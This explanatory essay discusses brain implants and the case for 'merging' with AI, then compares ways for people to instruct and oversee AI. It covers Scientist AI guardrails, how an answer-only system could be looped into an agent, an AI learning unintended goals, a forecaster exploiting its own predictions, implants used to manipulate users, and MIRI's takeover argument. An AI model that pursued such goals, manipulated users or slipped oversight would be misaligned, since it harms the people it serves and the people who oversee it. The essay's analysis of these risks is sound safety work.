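Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a broader case for merging with AI in his 2017 essay *The Merge*. Unlike Musk, who mainly wants people to keep up with AI, Altman mainly wanted to avoid conflict with it. He argued that two species that both want to be dominant will come into conflict, so "a merge is probably our best-case scenario". Otherwise, people might serve as "the biological bootloader for digital intelligence" and then fade away. He thought the merge had already begun with phones and social media feeds, and that it could continue with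 electrodes or with people becoming "really close friends with a chatbot".

### How the devices work

Most devices with good results read from the motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls movement, including the movements of speech. When someone tries to say a word, neurons there become active even if disease has cut them off from the muscles. In *The Merge*, a magazine article with the same title as Altman's essay, Vance describes how Noland Arbaugh, who is paralysed from the neck down, received Neuralink's first implant in January 2024. A surgeon removed a circle of skull, and a robot sewed fine threads carrying electrodes into his motor cortex. The electrodes pick up signals from nearby neurons, and the implant sends them wirelessly to a computer.

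The computer has to learn what the brain signals mean. To train a speech decoder, researchers typically record a participant's brain activity while the participant tries to say sentences shown on a screen. A neural network learns which patterns of activity go with which speech sounds. When the participant tries to say something new, the network estimates the probability of each sound several times a second. A language model then chooses the words that best fit both the sounds and the rest of the sentence. For example, if the signals fit "chip" and "ship" equally well, the model will choose "ship" after "the captain of the". A cursor decoder is simpler and converts attempted hand movements into the cursor's speed and direction, and into clicks. All of these systems decode deliberate attempts to speak or move, and they can't read a person's private thoughts in general.

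Reading the brain without surgery is harder because the skull blurs or weakens most signals. Several companies are trying ultrasound. Active neurons draw in more blood, and Aleph's *Ultrasound imaging of the brain* (2026) explains how sound waves scattered by red blood cells can map that flow. Aleph argues that 1,000 electrodes capture at most 0.001% of the brain, while ultrasound could in principle record from a million points. In June the company published a detailed three-dimensional image of the blood vessels in a living person's brain, taken through the skull, but it did not decode any words or intentions from the image. Blood flow also lags behind neural activity by a second or more, which would make conversation awkward.

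Writing information into the brain is much less advanced. The most successful devices are cochlear implants, which stimulate the auditory nerve with about 20 electrodes and help many deaf people learn to follow speech. Electrodes in the visual cortex can make blind people see spots of light, and electrodes in the area for touch can produce a sensation in a paralysed hand. No device can convey the meaning of a sentence, let alone an idea, except through the senses. One proposal is sonogenetics, which Neurotech Reports' *Sonogenetics Offers Promise to Startup Neurotech Firms* describes as using gene delivery to make chosen cells respond to ultrasound. This could make writing more precise, but it would require altering cells in the user's brain.

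### Results and announcements

The best evidence comes from Casey Harrell, who has amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerves controlling movement. Researchers at the University of California, Davis, implanted four small arrays in his brain, with 256 electrodes in all. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (2026) reports that he used the system at home for more than 3,800 hours over nearly two years with no researchers present. He communicated 183,060 sentences at an average of 56 words a minute, controlled his computer and kept a full-time job. When he tried to say words shown on a screen, the decoder got more than 99% right from a vocabulary of 125,000. It did less well in everyday conversation, where Harrell rated 92% of his sentences as at least mostly correct.

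Neuralink has reported a faster result with far less evidence. On 28 October it announced that one participant in its speech trial had reached 75 words a minute in the first week of use, with a vocabulary of the same size and 5.8% of words wrong, or more than four a minute. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *马斯克旗下脑机公司Neuralink新突破* (2026), notes that Neuralink has not published a full paper or said what kind of test this was. The trial plans to include about six people, and its main purpose is to count harmful events over 12 months. A team at the University of California, San Francisco, had already reached 78 words a minute in 2023, as 老孙去也 (2026) points out in *让渐冻症患者开口的马斯克，还不是第一名*. In the same year a Stanford team reached 62, but with 23.8% of words wrong. Since then accuracy has improved much more than speed.

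A third group, the Texas company Paradromics, announced in September that the first person with its implant had used it to answer open-ended questions and talk to her grandchildren on the phone in her own words.

Researchers measure how fast people control a cursor with a brain implant in bits per second. A bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options, so picking one of 1,024 equally likely targets conveys 10 bits. In a 2017 Stanford study, three participants reached 1.4, 2.2 and 3.7 bits per second, according to Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second 'successful' human Neuralink implant*. By January 2026 Neuralink had 21 participants, and one of them, Nick, had exceeded 10 bits per second within his first week. Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) gives 8 to 10 as the usual rate for able-bodied people with a mouse, so implants can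 already match hands at this task.

Merge Labs, which Altman co-founded in a personal capacity, has so far announced aims but no results. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported a first funding round of about $250 million, and OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) says the company is working on interfaces with much higher bandwidth than today's. Merge's ultrasound technology will take decades to develop, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *OpenAI sets out to compete with Neuralink's 'brain chips'*, which draws on a report in *Nature*. Even so, investors are funding work on ultrasound. In October, Constantin (2026) reported in *'The pieces are finally in place'* that another ultrasound company, Bridge Neurotech, had raised $13.5 million.

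### How many bits a person can send and receive

Christophe Coupé and colleagues compared 17 languages in 2019 and found that speech carries an average of 39 bits per second. The rate differs little between languages because people speak more slowly in those that pack more information into each syllable. The biologists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimate that deliberate human behaviour carries only about 10 bits per second, a figure Paradromics cites when discussing what implants might achieve. For example, a fast typist who writes 120 words a minute, at five letters a word, types 10 letters a second. English is so predictable that each letter adds only about one bit, so she produces about 10 bits per second.

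The two figures conflict less than they seem to, because Coupé's team measured how predictable each syllable was from the one before it, while the typing estimate accounts for everything a reader could guess from context. The best speech implants are still slower than a healthy voice. By the typing measure, ordinary speech at 160 words a minute carries about 13 bits per second, compared with about 6 for Neuralink's 75 words a minute and about 5 for Harrell's 56.

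AI systems handle far more data. A vector of activations, the numbers a model computes at one layer for one word, might contain 8,192 numbers of 16 bits each, or 131,072 bits in total. The table shows how long sending one such vector would take at different rates.

| Channel | Bits per second | Time for one vector |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate behaviour | 10 | 3.6 hours |
| Speech | 40 | 55 minutes |
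| Paradromics' device benchmark | 200 | 11 minutes |
| Optic nerve, Vinge's estimate | 1,000,000 | 0.13 seconds |

The benchmark, from Paradromics' *Think Fast*, measures how much information the implant can carry, not how fast anyone has communicated through it. A complete record of these vectors for a 1,000-token answer from an 80-layer model would take 33 years to receive at 10 bits per second.

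These numbers exaggerate the problem, because the meaningful content of data can take far fewer bits than the raw data. A photograph may take up a hundred million bits, but someone who wants to know whether it shows a dog needs only one bit. The written descriptions that Anthropic's researchers obtained from activations run to about 500 tokens, or roughly 2,000 letters. At one bit per letter and 10 bits per second, a description would take a little over three minutes instead of 3.6 hours. Such descriptions are incomplete and sometimes wrong, but they shorten the task more than 60-fold at the same bit rate.

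### The argument for merging

Neither Musk nor Altman sets out his case as a formal argument, but the case for keeping up with AI through an implant needs four premises:

1. What mainly stops people from keeping up with AI is the low rate at which they exchange information with it.
2. Devices can raise that rate substantially.
3. With a high enough rate, people would understand what the AI is doing.
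4. People who understand it would remain relevant, in the sense that their judgment would still make a difference to decisions.

Bostrom disputed the first premise in *Superintelligence*. He argued that people already have a very fast connection for incoming information, because the eye sends the brain nearly 10 million bits per second and the visual cortex is very good at extracting meaning from them. Sending more data into the brain would not help people think faster unless the rest of the brain could also make sense of it. He also argued that a healthy person could get most of the benefits of an implant from a device outside her head, without the risk of infection or bleeding, and could upgrade it without surgery.

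The activation vector illustrates his point. A screen could show its 8,192 numbers as a grid of grey squares, 128 across and 64 down, and she would see the whole grid at a glance but learn nothing from it. The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's moves had a similar difficulty on a smaller scale. A chess move is a choice among about 30 legal moves, so it carries about five bits. A line of 20 moves carries about 100 bits and would take ten seconds to transmit at 10 bits per second. The players could study such lines for as long as they liked, but they still got more than half of the new puzzles wrong because they had trouble working out the idea behind the moves.

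The premise is more plausible for information going out of the brain. Harrell was limited by his output, and an implant greatly increased it. Someone supervising a hundred fast AI agents might also be limited by how quickly she could tell them what she wanted. Landymore reports in *Sam Altman Funding Biomedical Startup to Read Human Brain Using Sound Waves* that Altman has said he would "like to be able to think something and have ChatGPT respond to it". That would make a chatbot more convenient, but it wouldn't help him understand the reply.

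The second premise has some support. The best rates for controlling a cursor with an implant have almost tripled since 2017. After Neuralink's second implant, Musk predicted results that would beat the world record "by orders of magnitude". But implants are now about as fast as a computer mouse, and if deliberate behaviour is limited to about 10 bits per second, an implant that reads it can't go much faster. A faster one would have to read something else, such as reactions people never meant to send. Electrodes also fail. Musk said that only 10% to 15% of those in Arbaugh's implant were working, and 39% of those in the second patient's.

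For sending information into the brain, Vinge thought that adding a new high-bandwidth channel would be vastly harder than using one of the brain's existing paths. He suspected the new channel might have to be in place while the brain was still developing, and proposed trying this in animal embryos. Bostrom gave another reason for doubt, which is that each person's neurons represent a concept such as "electron" in their own way, so a device would have to learn a separate translation for every user. Cochlear implants show that brains can do some of this translation themselves by learning to interpret a crude new signal, but learning to hear vowels is much simpler than receiving a theory.

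### When the machine part does the thinking

Suppose the engineers solve all of this, and a doctor has an implant connected to an AI system. When she looks at a patient's notes, she immediately and correctly concludes that the usual drug would be dangerous. The conclusion comes to her as easily as a friend's name, and she has no sense of being told it.

A doctor who learns through a brain implant that a drug is dangerous has received a conclusion without the reasoning behind it. She can usually test an ordinary hunch against other things she knows, but this one rests on a calculation done outside her brain. If a colleague asks why the drug is dangerous, the implant could supply a reason just as smoothly, whether or not it is the real one. She may be worse placed than someone who reads the same advice on a screen and at least knows whose advice it is. Her colleagues could test whether she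 has understood anything by switching off the implant and giving her a similar case.

A defender of merging can object that this test assumes what it is meant to prove. In 1998 the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers described Otto, a man with memory loss who writes everything down in a notebook. They argued that the notebook is part of his mind because it serves as his memory. Nobody would test Otto's memory by taking away his notebook, so perhaps nobody should test the doctor's understanding without her implant. If so, the understanding belongs to the doctor and the AI together.

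It may be right to describe the doctor and the AI as one mind, but that leaves open who is in charge. Otto wrote his notebook himself and can read every page. The doctor can't inspect what the AI contributes, and someone else may change it overnight. If the two count as one mind, the AI does nearly all the thinking and the human part agrees with it. Who is in charge still depends on whether the human part could recognise a mistake and reject it. The merged doctor might understand everything in the philosophers' sense while the woman herself had no real influence over its decisions.

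This also weakens the fourth premise. Vinge suggested letting teams of people and computers enter chess tournaments, and for some years such teams beat programs playing alone. As the programs improved, the human players had less and less to add. A person joined to an AI by a perfect link could end up in the same position, since a rival system would save time by leaving the human part out. Hyperdimensional expects people to lose their collective grasp on the world without an "accelerated fusion of man and machine". It is probably right to worry about that loss, but fusion would prevent it only if the human part still had something to contribute.

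People could stay relevant with a much slower link if others had good reason to defer to their choices. Ten bits are enough to choose among 1,024 plans, and one bit is enough to veto a plan. A judge's verdict carries hardly any information but can still send someone to prison. People in that position need an accurate grasp of the options and the authority to decide between them, and neither depends much on the speed of the link.

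### Whether merging would align interests

Altman's argument would still hold even if bandwidth turned out not to matter. He wants people and AI to form "one team where all members care about the well-being of everyone else". If merging gave people and machines the same interests, a person might not need to understand or check the AI she had merged with.

Licklider's fig tree and insect can cooperate without caring about each other, because neither can reproduce without the other. A connected AI would have a similar reason to look after its human partner if it depended on her for something it could not get elsewhere. Early on it might, because she owns the bank account or has the legal right to sign. But the dependence could end as soon as AI systems acquired those things themselves, and the connection would not restore it. Hudson (2017), in a reply to Altman, pointed out that Altman's merge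 "assumes the machines will want to bring us with them", so the merge can't be what guarantees their good intentions.

Physical connection doesn't create shared aims either. Neuralink's participants are connected to a computer all day, and the computer has no stake in their welfare. An AI connected the same way would have whatever aims its training had given it. The link could help modestly with alignment by giving the AI better evidence of what its user wants. For example, an implant that detected doubt or distress might alert the AI that it had misunderstood an instruction. But those signals would be just as useful to a system trying to manipulate the user.

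Merging people with AI might also carry over harmful human motives. Vinge thought that people had evolved to treat competition as deadly, and that a mind built from scratch might be kinder than one with a core "based on fang and talon". If he is right, a merged mind could combine a machine's abilities with a person's jealousy or ambition.

Other critics reject the goal itself. Truthdig's *Sam Altman's Dangerous Singularity Delusions* argues that Altman's good outcome would itself mean human extinction. Whether it would depends on how much a person can change and still count as human, and on whether people who stayed unaltered could live well. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Merge We're Not Ready For* (2026) criticizes Altman's essay for presenting the near future as fate. That framing leaves little room for people who would prefer not to merge. Altman's public emphasis has changed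 since the essay, which The Nation (2026) contrasts with his statement in May that OpenAI wants to build tools to "augment and elevate people", not "entities to replace them".

### Influence from the machine, and who gets a link

Altman's essay contains a good argument against his own proposal. Writing about social media, he admitted that he had "a very hard time resisting what the algorithms want me to do". Those algorithms could reach him only through a screen, and he could put down his phone. A device that could both stimulate the brain and record its response could try a message, measure its effect and adjust the next one before the user noticed the first. Current implants for speech and cursor control mostly record brain activity, so this danger depends on technology that barely exists.

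A milder form of influence is already possible, since AI has to interpret weak signals. OpenAI expects high-bandwidth interfaces to use AI that can "interpret intent" and work with "limited and noisy signals". The weaker the signal, the more the system has to fill in, and the result will tend to be fluent even when it is wrong. If a man tries to say that he does not want an operation and the decoder drops the "not", his family will hear a fluent sentence in his own synthesised voice. Harrell can see his sentences on a screen and mark the bad ones. A faster system that acted on his inferred intentions before he had reviewed them would remove that safeguard.

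An AI system is also harder to stop using when it is connected through a brain implant, because removing the implant requires surgery, while leaving an online service only requires closing an account. The patient may also depend on one company for repairs and software. When the company Second Sight ran short of money and abandoned its retinal implants, several hundred blind people were left with unsupported devices in their eyes. Losing support would be far worse for someone who had come to think with the help of an implant.

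Access is the remaining problem. Someone who read Vinge's paper before publication warned that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite". So far the recipients are people with severe disabilities, and nobody could reasonably begrudge Harrell his advantage over other people with ALS. It would be different if an implant made a healthy trader or general much more capable. Rivals would feel pressure to have the same operation, even if they thought it unwise, and most people in the world could not afford it. Speech implants still have no settled price, and 老孙去也 lists the costs of surgery, maintenance and training among the obstacles to wider use. If merging did keep people relevant, those who could pay would benefit first and gain more power over everyone else.

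## Arrangements in which people give the instructions

Whether or not brain implants succeed, most people will deal with AI without one, and most plans for living alongside AI assume that people will give it instructions. An instruction could be a question to answer, a list of permitted actions, a list of things to leave alone, or a request to do whatever people would want if they understood more. People could also instruct narrower systems instead of building general superintelligence. In general, the more freedom the instructions give an AI, the more it can do for people and the less of its work they can check.

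### Systems that only answer questions

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio thinks the main danger is building AI systems as agents, which pursue goals by acting in the world. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes an alternative called Scientist AI, which would only answer questions. The paper divides agency into intelligence, the means to act, and goals. Scientist AI would have a great deal of intelligence, very limited means to act and no goals. One part would propose theories to explain the evidence, and another would use those theories to estimate how likely a given answer is to be correct. A doctor could ask whether a new drug will damage her patient's kidneys, and the system would give a probability, such as 12%, with an explanation she could ask more about.

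A language model can already estimate how likely a claim is to be true, but Bengio and colleagues distrust the way it learned to do this. Pretraining teaches a model to continue human writing, so it may pick up human drives such as self-preservation, and later training rewards answers that people like. The training data for Scientist AI would instead record who said what. If someone wrote "AI will never surpass humans", the data would record that this person wrote it, and the system would have to estimate from everything else whether the claim is true.

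Its training would also ignore the effects of its answers. A forecast that a candidate will lose an election can discourage her supporters and make her loss more likely. A system rewarded for accurate forecasts might learn to exploit this. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) therefore requires that nothing that happens after a prediction is released can influence training. The earlier paper adds that users could ask for forecasts about an imaginary world in which the system does not exist.

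The 2026 paper proves that, under certain assumptions, such training is unlikely to produce a dangerous system. A guardrail would use the system itself to estimate the risk that an answer would cause harm, and would withhold the answer if the risk was too high. To cause a disaster despite the guardrail, the system would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. If this took 20 underestimates, each with an independent one-in-ten chance of arising by accident, the chance of all 20 occurring together would be one in 10^20.

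Real errors are seldom independent, so the proof has to assume that training doesn't favour the dangerous combinations. Bengio and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that nothing in training rewards those combinations. Their proof does not cover misuse, or honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. The step that turns raw text into labelled claims exists only as a list of requirements. *AI Safety* (2026) argues that the system would still need independent verification and operational controls.

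With Scientist AI, people would make all the decisions and could withdraw by no longer asking it questions. But they could easily turn it into an agent. A user could ask what an agent would do next to reach some goal, do it, report the result and ask again. A short program could run this loop without her. The 2025 paper proposes using another copy of Scientist AI to block dangerous requests, and says that a guard must be at least as capable as the system it guards. People would then depend on one superintelligent system to judge another, which is also a problem in scalable oversight.

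### Systems that may act

People could let an AI act but limit it to actions they recognise. A system that managed a hospital's wards could bring a patient's scan forward for reasons no doctor could follow, but it could use only procedures that a doctor could identify. The staff could check what it did and veto any action, even without knowing why it chose that action.

A looser arrangement sets up a protected sphere, in which people might, for example, forbid an AI to alter human bodies, homes or elections but leave it free everywhere else. They would have to check only whether it crossed the boundary. But they would have to define that boundary in human concepts, which may not correspond to anything real. Conitzer mentions an example from earlier work on alignment, in which people care about what happens to ghosts and the AI realises that there are no ghosts.

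In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed the loosest arrangement, which he called coherent extrapolated volition. The AI would work out what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and act on that. For example, if a man asks for box A because he believes it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, an AI that cares about what he wants should give him box B. Yudkowsky meant to extend this to everyone's deepest wishes. The AI would act where people's extrapolated wishes agreed and hold back where they conflicted. He also considered a "last judge", a person who could look at the outcome and veto it but not change it. He has since said the scheme is too complicated for the first such AI anyone builds.

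The remaining option is to withhold general superintelligence and use systems that are less capable in some important way. Bengio and colleagues suggest several ways to do this, such as restricting a system's knowledge to one field, limiting the actions it can take, or letting it plan only a short way ahead.

| Form | Who decides | Who can check | How people withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | People, using the AI's answers | People, where events or evidence confirm an answer | They stop asking |
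| Recognisable actions | People set the aims and limits, and the AI chooses within them | People can check the actions but perhaps not the reasons | They veto an action or stop the system |
| Protected sphere | People inside the sphere, the AI outside it | People can check the boundary | They can keep the AI out but may be unable to undo what it does elsewhere |
| Extrapolated preferences | The AI, on people's behalf | Nobody fully, because the better-informed people it consults are imaginary | Only through a veto that the designers have added |
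| Narrower systems | People | Experts in each field, up to a point | They switch off one system and keep the rest |

### Humans who work for ants

Conitzer uses a thought experiment to ask whether any of these forms would satisfy the people who gave the instructions. Since nobody can describe options that humans are unable to imagine, he writes seven short memoirs by imagined humans who serve ants. The humans do what the ants would want by the ants' own concepts, which may differ from what a human would consider good care. Conitzer assumes that the alignment works technically and asks only whether the ants should be pleased with it. He names Scientist AI as an example of one arrangement, and most of the others match the five forms fairly clearly.

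In the first memoir, the humans build bridges for the ants and kill anteaters with spears. They find this deeply satisfying and never develop science, so when the ants start dying of a disease, they don't know what to do. These humans are most like narrower AI systems, which are better than their owners at certain tasks and useless outside them.

The humans in the second memoir are free to act as they like, but their reward is the satisfaction of killing anteaters. They therefore breed anteaters on farms that cover much of the land, drop them beside the colonies and spear them. Sometimes an anteater eats many ants first, which saddens the humans. The ants could not have foreseen this, and nobody could explain it to them afterwards, because they cannot form the concept of an anteater farm. This memoir describes the kind of disaster that restrictions on an AI are meant to prevent, and it doesn't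 match any of the five forms.

In two of the memoirs, the humans may take only actions that ants can recognise. In the third memoir, the humans study the world in their spare time and soon identify the fungus that is killing the ants, but they go on building bridges and fighting predators as before. After many colonies have collapsed, they have fewer bridges to build and more time to study. In the fifth, they may act on their theories as long as the action itself is familiar to ants. They lead infected ants away from the colony and keep others from following, which slows the fungus but doesn't stop it. An antifungal would stop it, but they can't use one because it is too far beyond what an ant could understand.

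In the fourth memoir, the humans may only give the ants information, an arrangement Conitzer compares to Scientist AI. They learn to tell the ants where food and predators are, though an ant that knows where a predator is can't always escape it. The humans never manage to explain infectious disease.

In the sixth memoir, the protected sphere is the Ant Hill, which is sacred, and the humans may do anything that leaves it unchanged. They fill Mars with laboratories, take over other planets and prepare to move the Earth to safety as the Sun evolves. They do all this to protect the ants, who don't know what a planet is. The ants are safe, but the rule prevents them from living on other planets, which they might have liked even if the ant hills there were slightly different.

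The last memoir, narrated by an engineer who designs spaceships for ants, deals with extrapolated preferences. After some controversy, a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences has ruled that ants would probably want to travel at close to the speed of light, so that they could watch other colonies develop faster. Conitzer doubts that there is a fact about what ants would want, because an ant that understood the choice would no longer be much like an ant. The Council might instead maximise the ants' pleasure minus their pain, but that would mostly reflect its own view of what is good for them.

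The memoirs leave the ants with a dilemma:

1. The ants' rules either confine the humans to what ants can understand or leave them free to go beyond it.
2. If the rules confine them, the humans may not use the antifungal, and the colonies die.
3. If the humans are free, the ants cannot tell a plan to make an antifungal from a plan to farm anteaters.
4. So the ants must give up either the help they most need or their ability to judge what the humans are doing.

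The third step is too strong, because ants could notice results. If fewer ants die after the humans start spraying something, the ants have some reason to let them continue, even with no concept of a fungus. People rely on results in the same way when they take a drug whose mechanism nobody knows. But results are good evidence only if the harm is visible and its cause is clear. If humans ran an anteater farm nearby, the ants would see a predator appear and a human kill it. Not knowing where the predator came from, they might well conclude that they needed more humans.

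### How much people resemble the ants

The most obvious reply is that AI may never be as far ahead of people as people are of ants. Conitzer finds it implausible, given how recently humans appeared, that human intelligence is already close to a local maximum, a point from which small changes bring no improvement. If it were, an AI built along similar lines would get only a little further. He thinks it more realistic that AI will be vastly superior in some respects and inferior in others, and he accepts that many alignment methods make sense for systems like that. But he warns that the methods researchers can test today are the least likely to work on an AI that is as far ahead of people as people are of ants.

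In one case he describes, people would keep a permanent role because the AI, even if it surpassed them intellectually, would have no access to what it is like to be human. Similarly, a colour scientist who had never left a black-and-white room would not know what red looks like. People could then go on telling the AI something it couldn't work out for itself. Ants might likewise have been able to tell the Council about being an ant, but not about spaceships.

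Another reply is that people, unlike ants, can build up concepts over generations. Conitzer takes this more seriously and agrees that people still have a great deal to learn, but he isn't confident that they could learn everything that matters. History gives some grounds for hope, since doctors in 1700 could no more have understood an antifungal than the ants could, and medical students now learn about antifungals in an afternoon.

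Learning over generations can also be too slow. People took more than 250 years to get from the first microscopes to the germ theory of disease, and a dying colony can't wait that long. If an AI far ahead of people proposes an urgent remedy, the people affected will have to decide before they understand it, even if their grandchildren eventually will. A rule that the AI may act only in ways people can recognise would therefore do the most harm in emergencies and the least in slow work such as mathematics, where lives don't depend on how quickly people catch up.

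People might also settle for less than the best. Conitzer grants that some of the memoirs may not be so bad, and that people may be content to miss some of what the universe has to offer. He asks only that anyone who proposes such an arrangement admit what people would give up. This condition is reasonable, and the protected sphere meets it better than the other arrangements because its ants at least survive, while ants that have only advisers, or helpers limited to familiar actions, risk losing their colonies.

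Conitzer ends by suggesting a larger difficulty, that aligning a superintelligence really well may require solving all the problems of philosophy. If there are objective facts about right and wrong, a superintelligence might discover them, and people could feel easier about leaving decisions to it. But they might not like the answer, which in his example is to let humanity gradually die out and fill the universe with a particular kind of lizard. If there are no such facts, the AI has only people's own confused wishes to guide it. He hopes that people could find good approximate solutions, as computer scientists often do for problems they can't solve exactly, perhaps over a long period of reflection.

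### Prescriptions in Utah

In Utah, an AI system already makes some decisions that only doctors used to make. A pilot program that began in October 2026 lets a system from Nolla Health issue new prescriptions for acne. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), the system looks at photographs of the patient's face and structured medical information, then picks from a set of preapproved treatments. It cannot invent a treatment, prescribe pills or handle severe acne. This is the arrangement in which people can recognise the AI's actions, since doctors know every treatment on the list.

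The checking loosens in three stages. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves each prescription before the patient gets it. For the next 500, the system prescribes on its own and a physician reviews its decisions afterwards, every day. After that, a physician reviews a sample once a week. The company says clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in real cases.

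If the physician finds no dangerous mistake in 100 prescriptions, the true rate of such mistakes could still be as high as about 3%, because a system with that rate would produce 100 safe prescriptions in a row about one time in 20. By the same reasoning, 500 safe prescriptions would rule out rates much above 0.6%. That limit may be low enough for skin creams, but it would not be for chemotherapy.

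An earlier Utah pilot, in which AI renews existing prescriptions for $4 each, also moves from full review to sampling. A physician checks the first 250 renewals in each class of drug and then about 10% at random, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. At that rate, a mistake that occurs once has a 10% chance of being sampled, while one that recurs in 20 prescriptions has an 88% chance of being sampled at least once. Sampling is therefore much better at finding repeated errors than rare ones. In April, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical board signed a letter raising concerns about this pilot, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026).

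Several parties can withdraw from the acne pilot. A patient can see a dermatologist instead. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) limits the state's consent to twelve months and requires all the parties to sign any changes to the company's plan. It states that the state is not endorsing the system, and it forbids the company to use its terms of service to limit its liability for physical harm, so an injured patient can go to court. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, it could not have granted these terms alone, because the agency that regulates the profession has to take part. Federal law is less settled. Sara Gerke, a law professor, told ASCO AI in Oncology that the system may count as a medical device, which could require federal approval.

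In November, Utah published a draft law that would define meaningful review of medical AI. *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026) reports that the draft divides medical AI into systems that take no clinical action until a clinician decides, systems that act first under an approved written protocol, and systems that diagnose or prescribe "without meaningful review". Review is meaningful only if a licensed clinician evaluates the particular output for the particular patient before the patient receives it. By that definition, the acne pilot has meaningful review only for its first 100 patients.

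The scheme assumes that a physician can recognise a bad prescription. She can for acne, so it makes sense for her to check fewer prescriptions as the system's track record grows. If a future system prescribed a drug it had designed, her approval of the first 100 prescriptions would be weak evidence that they were good, and she would have to wait and see how the patients did.

### Faithful models and humanist superintelligence

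OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how it wants its models to behave, applies to far more people. The October 2026 version is organised around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI calls the first of these the foundation. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the company sets the outer boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both.

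OpenAI has rejected the idea that a model should act on its own view of what is good for humanity. *Our approach to the model spec*, which predates the October update, says that benefiting humanity is the company's aim but "not a goal we want our models to pursue autonomously". OpenAI argues that if models decided which instructions to obey based on what was good for society, the company would have to settle moral questions for everyone.

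But the new version also requires more than obedience. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models need to understand human intentions and values so that they can use good judgement where their instructions don't cover a situation. A woman might tell her agent to cancel every subscription she no longer uses, including her late mother's phone line, which she keeps for the voicemail greeting. A faithful agent would see from her messages that she wouldn't want to lose the line, and would leave it alone or ask. This is a small step towards extrapolated preferences, and it works because she would know at once whether the agent had understood her. If the agent were choosing between two gene therapies for her, she would find it much harder to tell whether it had guessed her wishes well.

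The Spec also sets out how OpenAI wants its models to behave, not how they actually behave. OpenAI says its current models do not yet fully meet it, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026). In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) considers most of the edits improvements but objects that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model or a reader what to do in hard cases. Users most need to know what a model will do in those cases.

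In November 2025 Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, proposed a "humanist superintelligence", meaning very advanced AI that always works in the service of people and stays within limits they have set. Each system would tend to specialise in particular problems, such as medical diagnosis or clean energy, and would not have a high degree of autonomy. People would decide what each system works on and could withdraw one without losing the others.

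The proposal depends on people being able to control a system by limiting its scope. Such a limit makes some things easier to check, since anyone can see that a medical system should not be trading shares. But a system that is superhuman at medicine is by definition better at it than the doctors who would check its work, so they would face the ants' dilemma again within that field. They could still judge it by whether patients recover. Microsoft has at least publicly raised the question of understanding. The Humanist Review's *On the Eve of Abundance* (2026), on a Microsoft site, presents a conversation between Suleyman and the historian Yuval Noah Harari about whether vastly greater intelligence will help people understand themselves or make the world harder to comprehend.

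### The case for not building superintelligence yet

Some people think that no set of instructions will be good enough in time, and that the right course is to wait. MIRI makes the most uncompromising case for this:

1. AI progress will not stop at the human level.
2. A superintelligence is very likely to behave as though it has goals.
3. With anything like today's methods, those goals are very likely to be the wrong ones.
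4. A superintelligence with the wrong goals would probably kill everyone.
5. Governments can still prevent this if they act aggressively enough.

In support of the first claim, MIRI points out that transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire. It also notes that the width of the birth canal limited the size of human brains, whereas engineers can often give an AI ten times the computing power by connecting ten times as many chips. The third claim is the most important for anyone who hopes to give instructions. Bengio and colleagues describe two ways it could come true. Developers may specify a goal that can be interpreted in a way they didn't intend, as lawmakers do when they leave a loophole. Or they may specify the goal perfectly, but the system learns a different one that produces the same behaviour in training and different behaviour afterwards.

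Bengio's own proposal conflicts with the second claim, since Scientist AI is supposed to be extremely capable without having goals. If it works as intended, people could have many of the benefits of superintelligence without an agent that might turn against them. No one has built a full version, so for now the disagreement does little to weaken MIRI's case against the agents that companies are developing.

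A much broader group has endorsed waiting. The Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence, published in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. Bengio and fellow AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton signed it. Requiring public support would give a say to people who have so far had none, whatever the experts conclude.

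The main reply is that people would also die during a delay. Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. About 170,000 people die every day, many of them from diseases and ageing that a superintelligence might learn to treat. Suppose that building it now carries a 20% risk of killing everyone, that success would end most such deaths, and that roughly 8% of the people alive today would die during a ten-year wait. If the wait cuts the risk to 10%, a typical person's chance of living to benefit rises from 80% to about 83%. If it cuts the risk only to 15%, that chance falls to about 78%. By this reckoning, a delay is worthwhile only if researchers would use it to make AI much safer. Bostrom finds that under many assumptions the best course is to develop the capability quickly and then pause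 briefly before full deployment.

MIRI's supporters can accept this arithmetic but reject the 20% figure. If the risk today is 95%, almost any useful delay is justified. The calculation also counts only people who are already alive. Extinction would prevent every later generation from existing, and anyone who cares about that should be willing to wait longer.

Companies and governments would also have to obey a prohibition. Bengio and colleagues describe companies competing for an enormous market and governments for military advantage, which makes it hard for any of them to stop alone. If the most careful developers stopped and the others didn't, the result could be worse than no prohibition. Bengio and colleagues see global coordination as the only solution, and they hope governments would agree more easily if safer systems already offered many of the benefits. MIRI's staff have drafted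 a treaty that would limit the scale of AI training and track the chips it needs.

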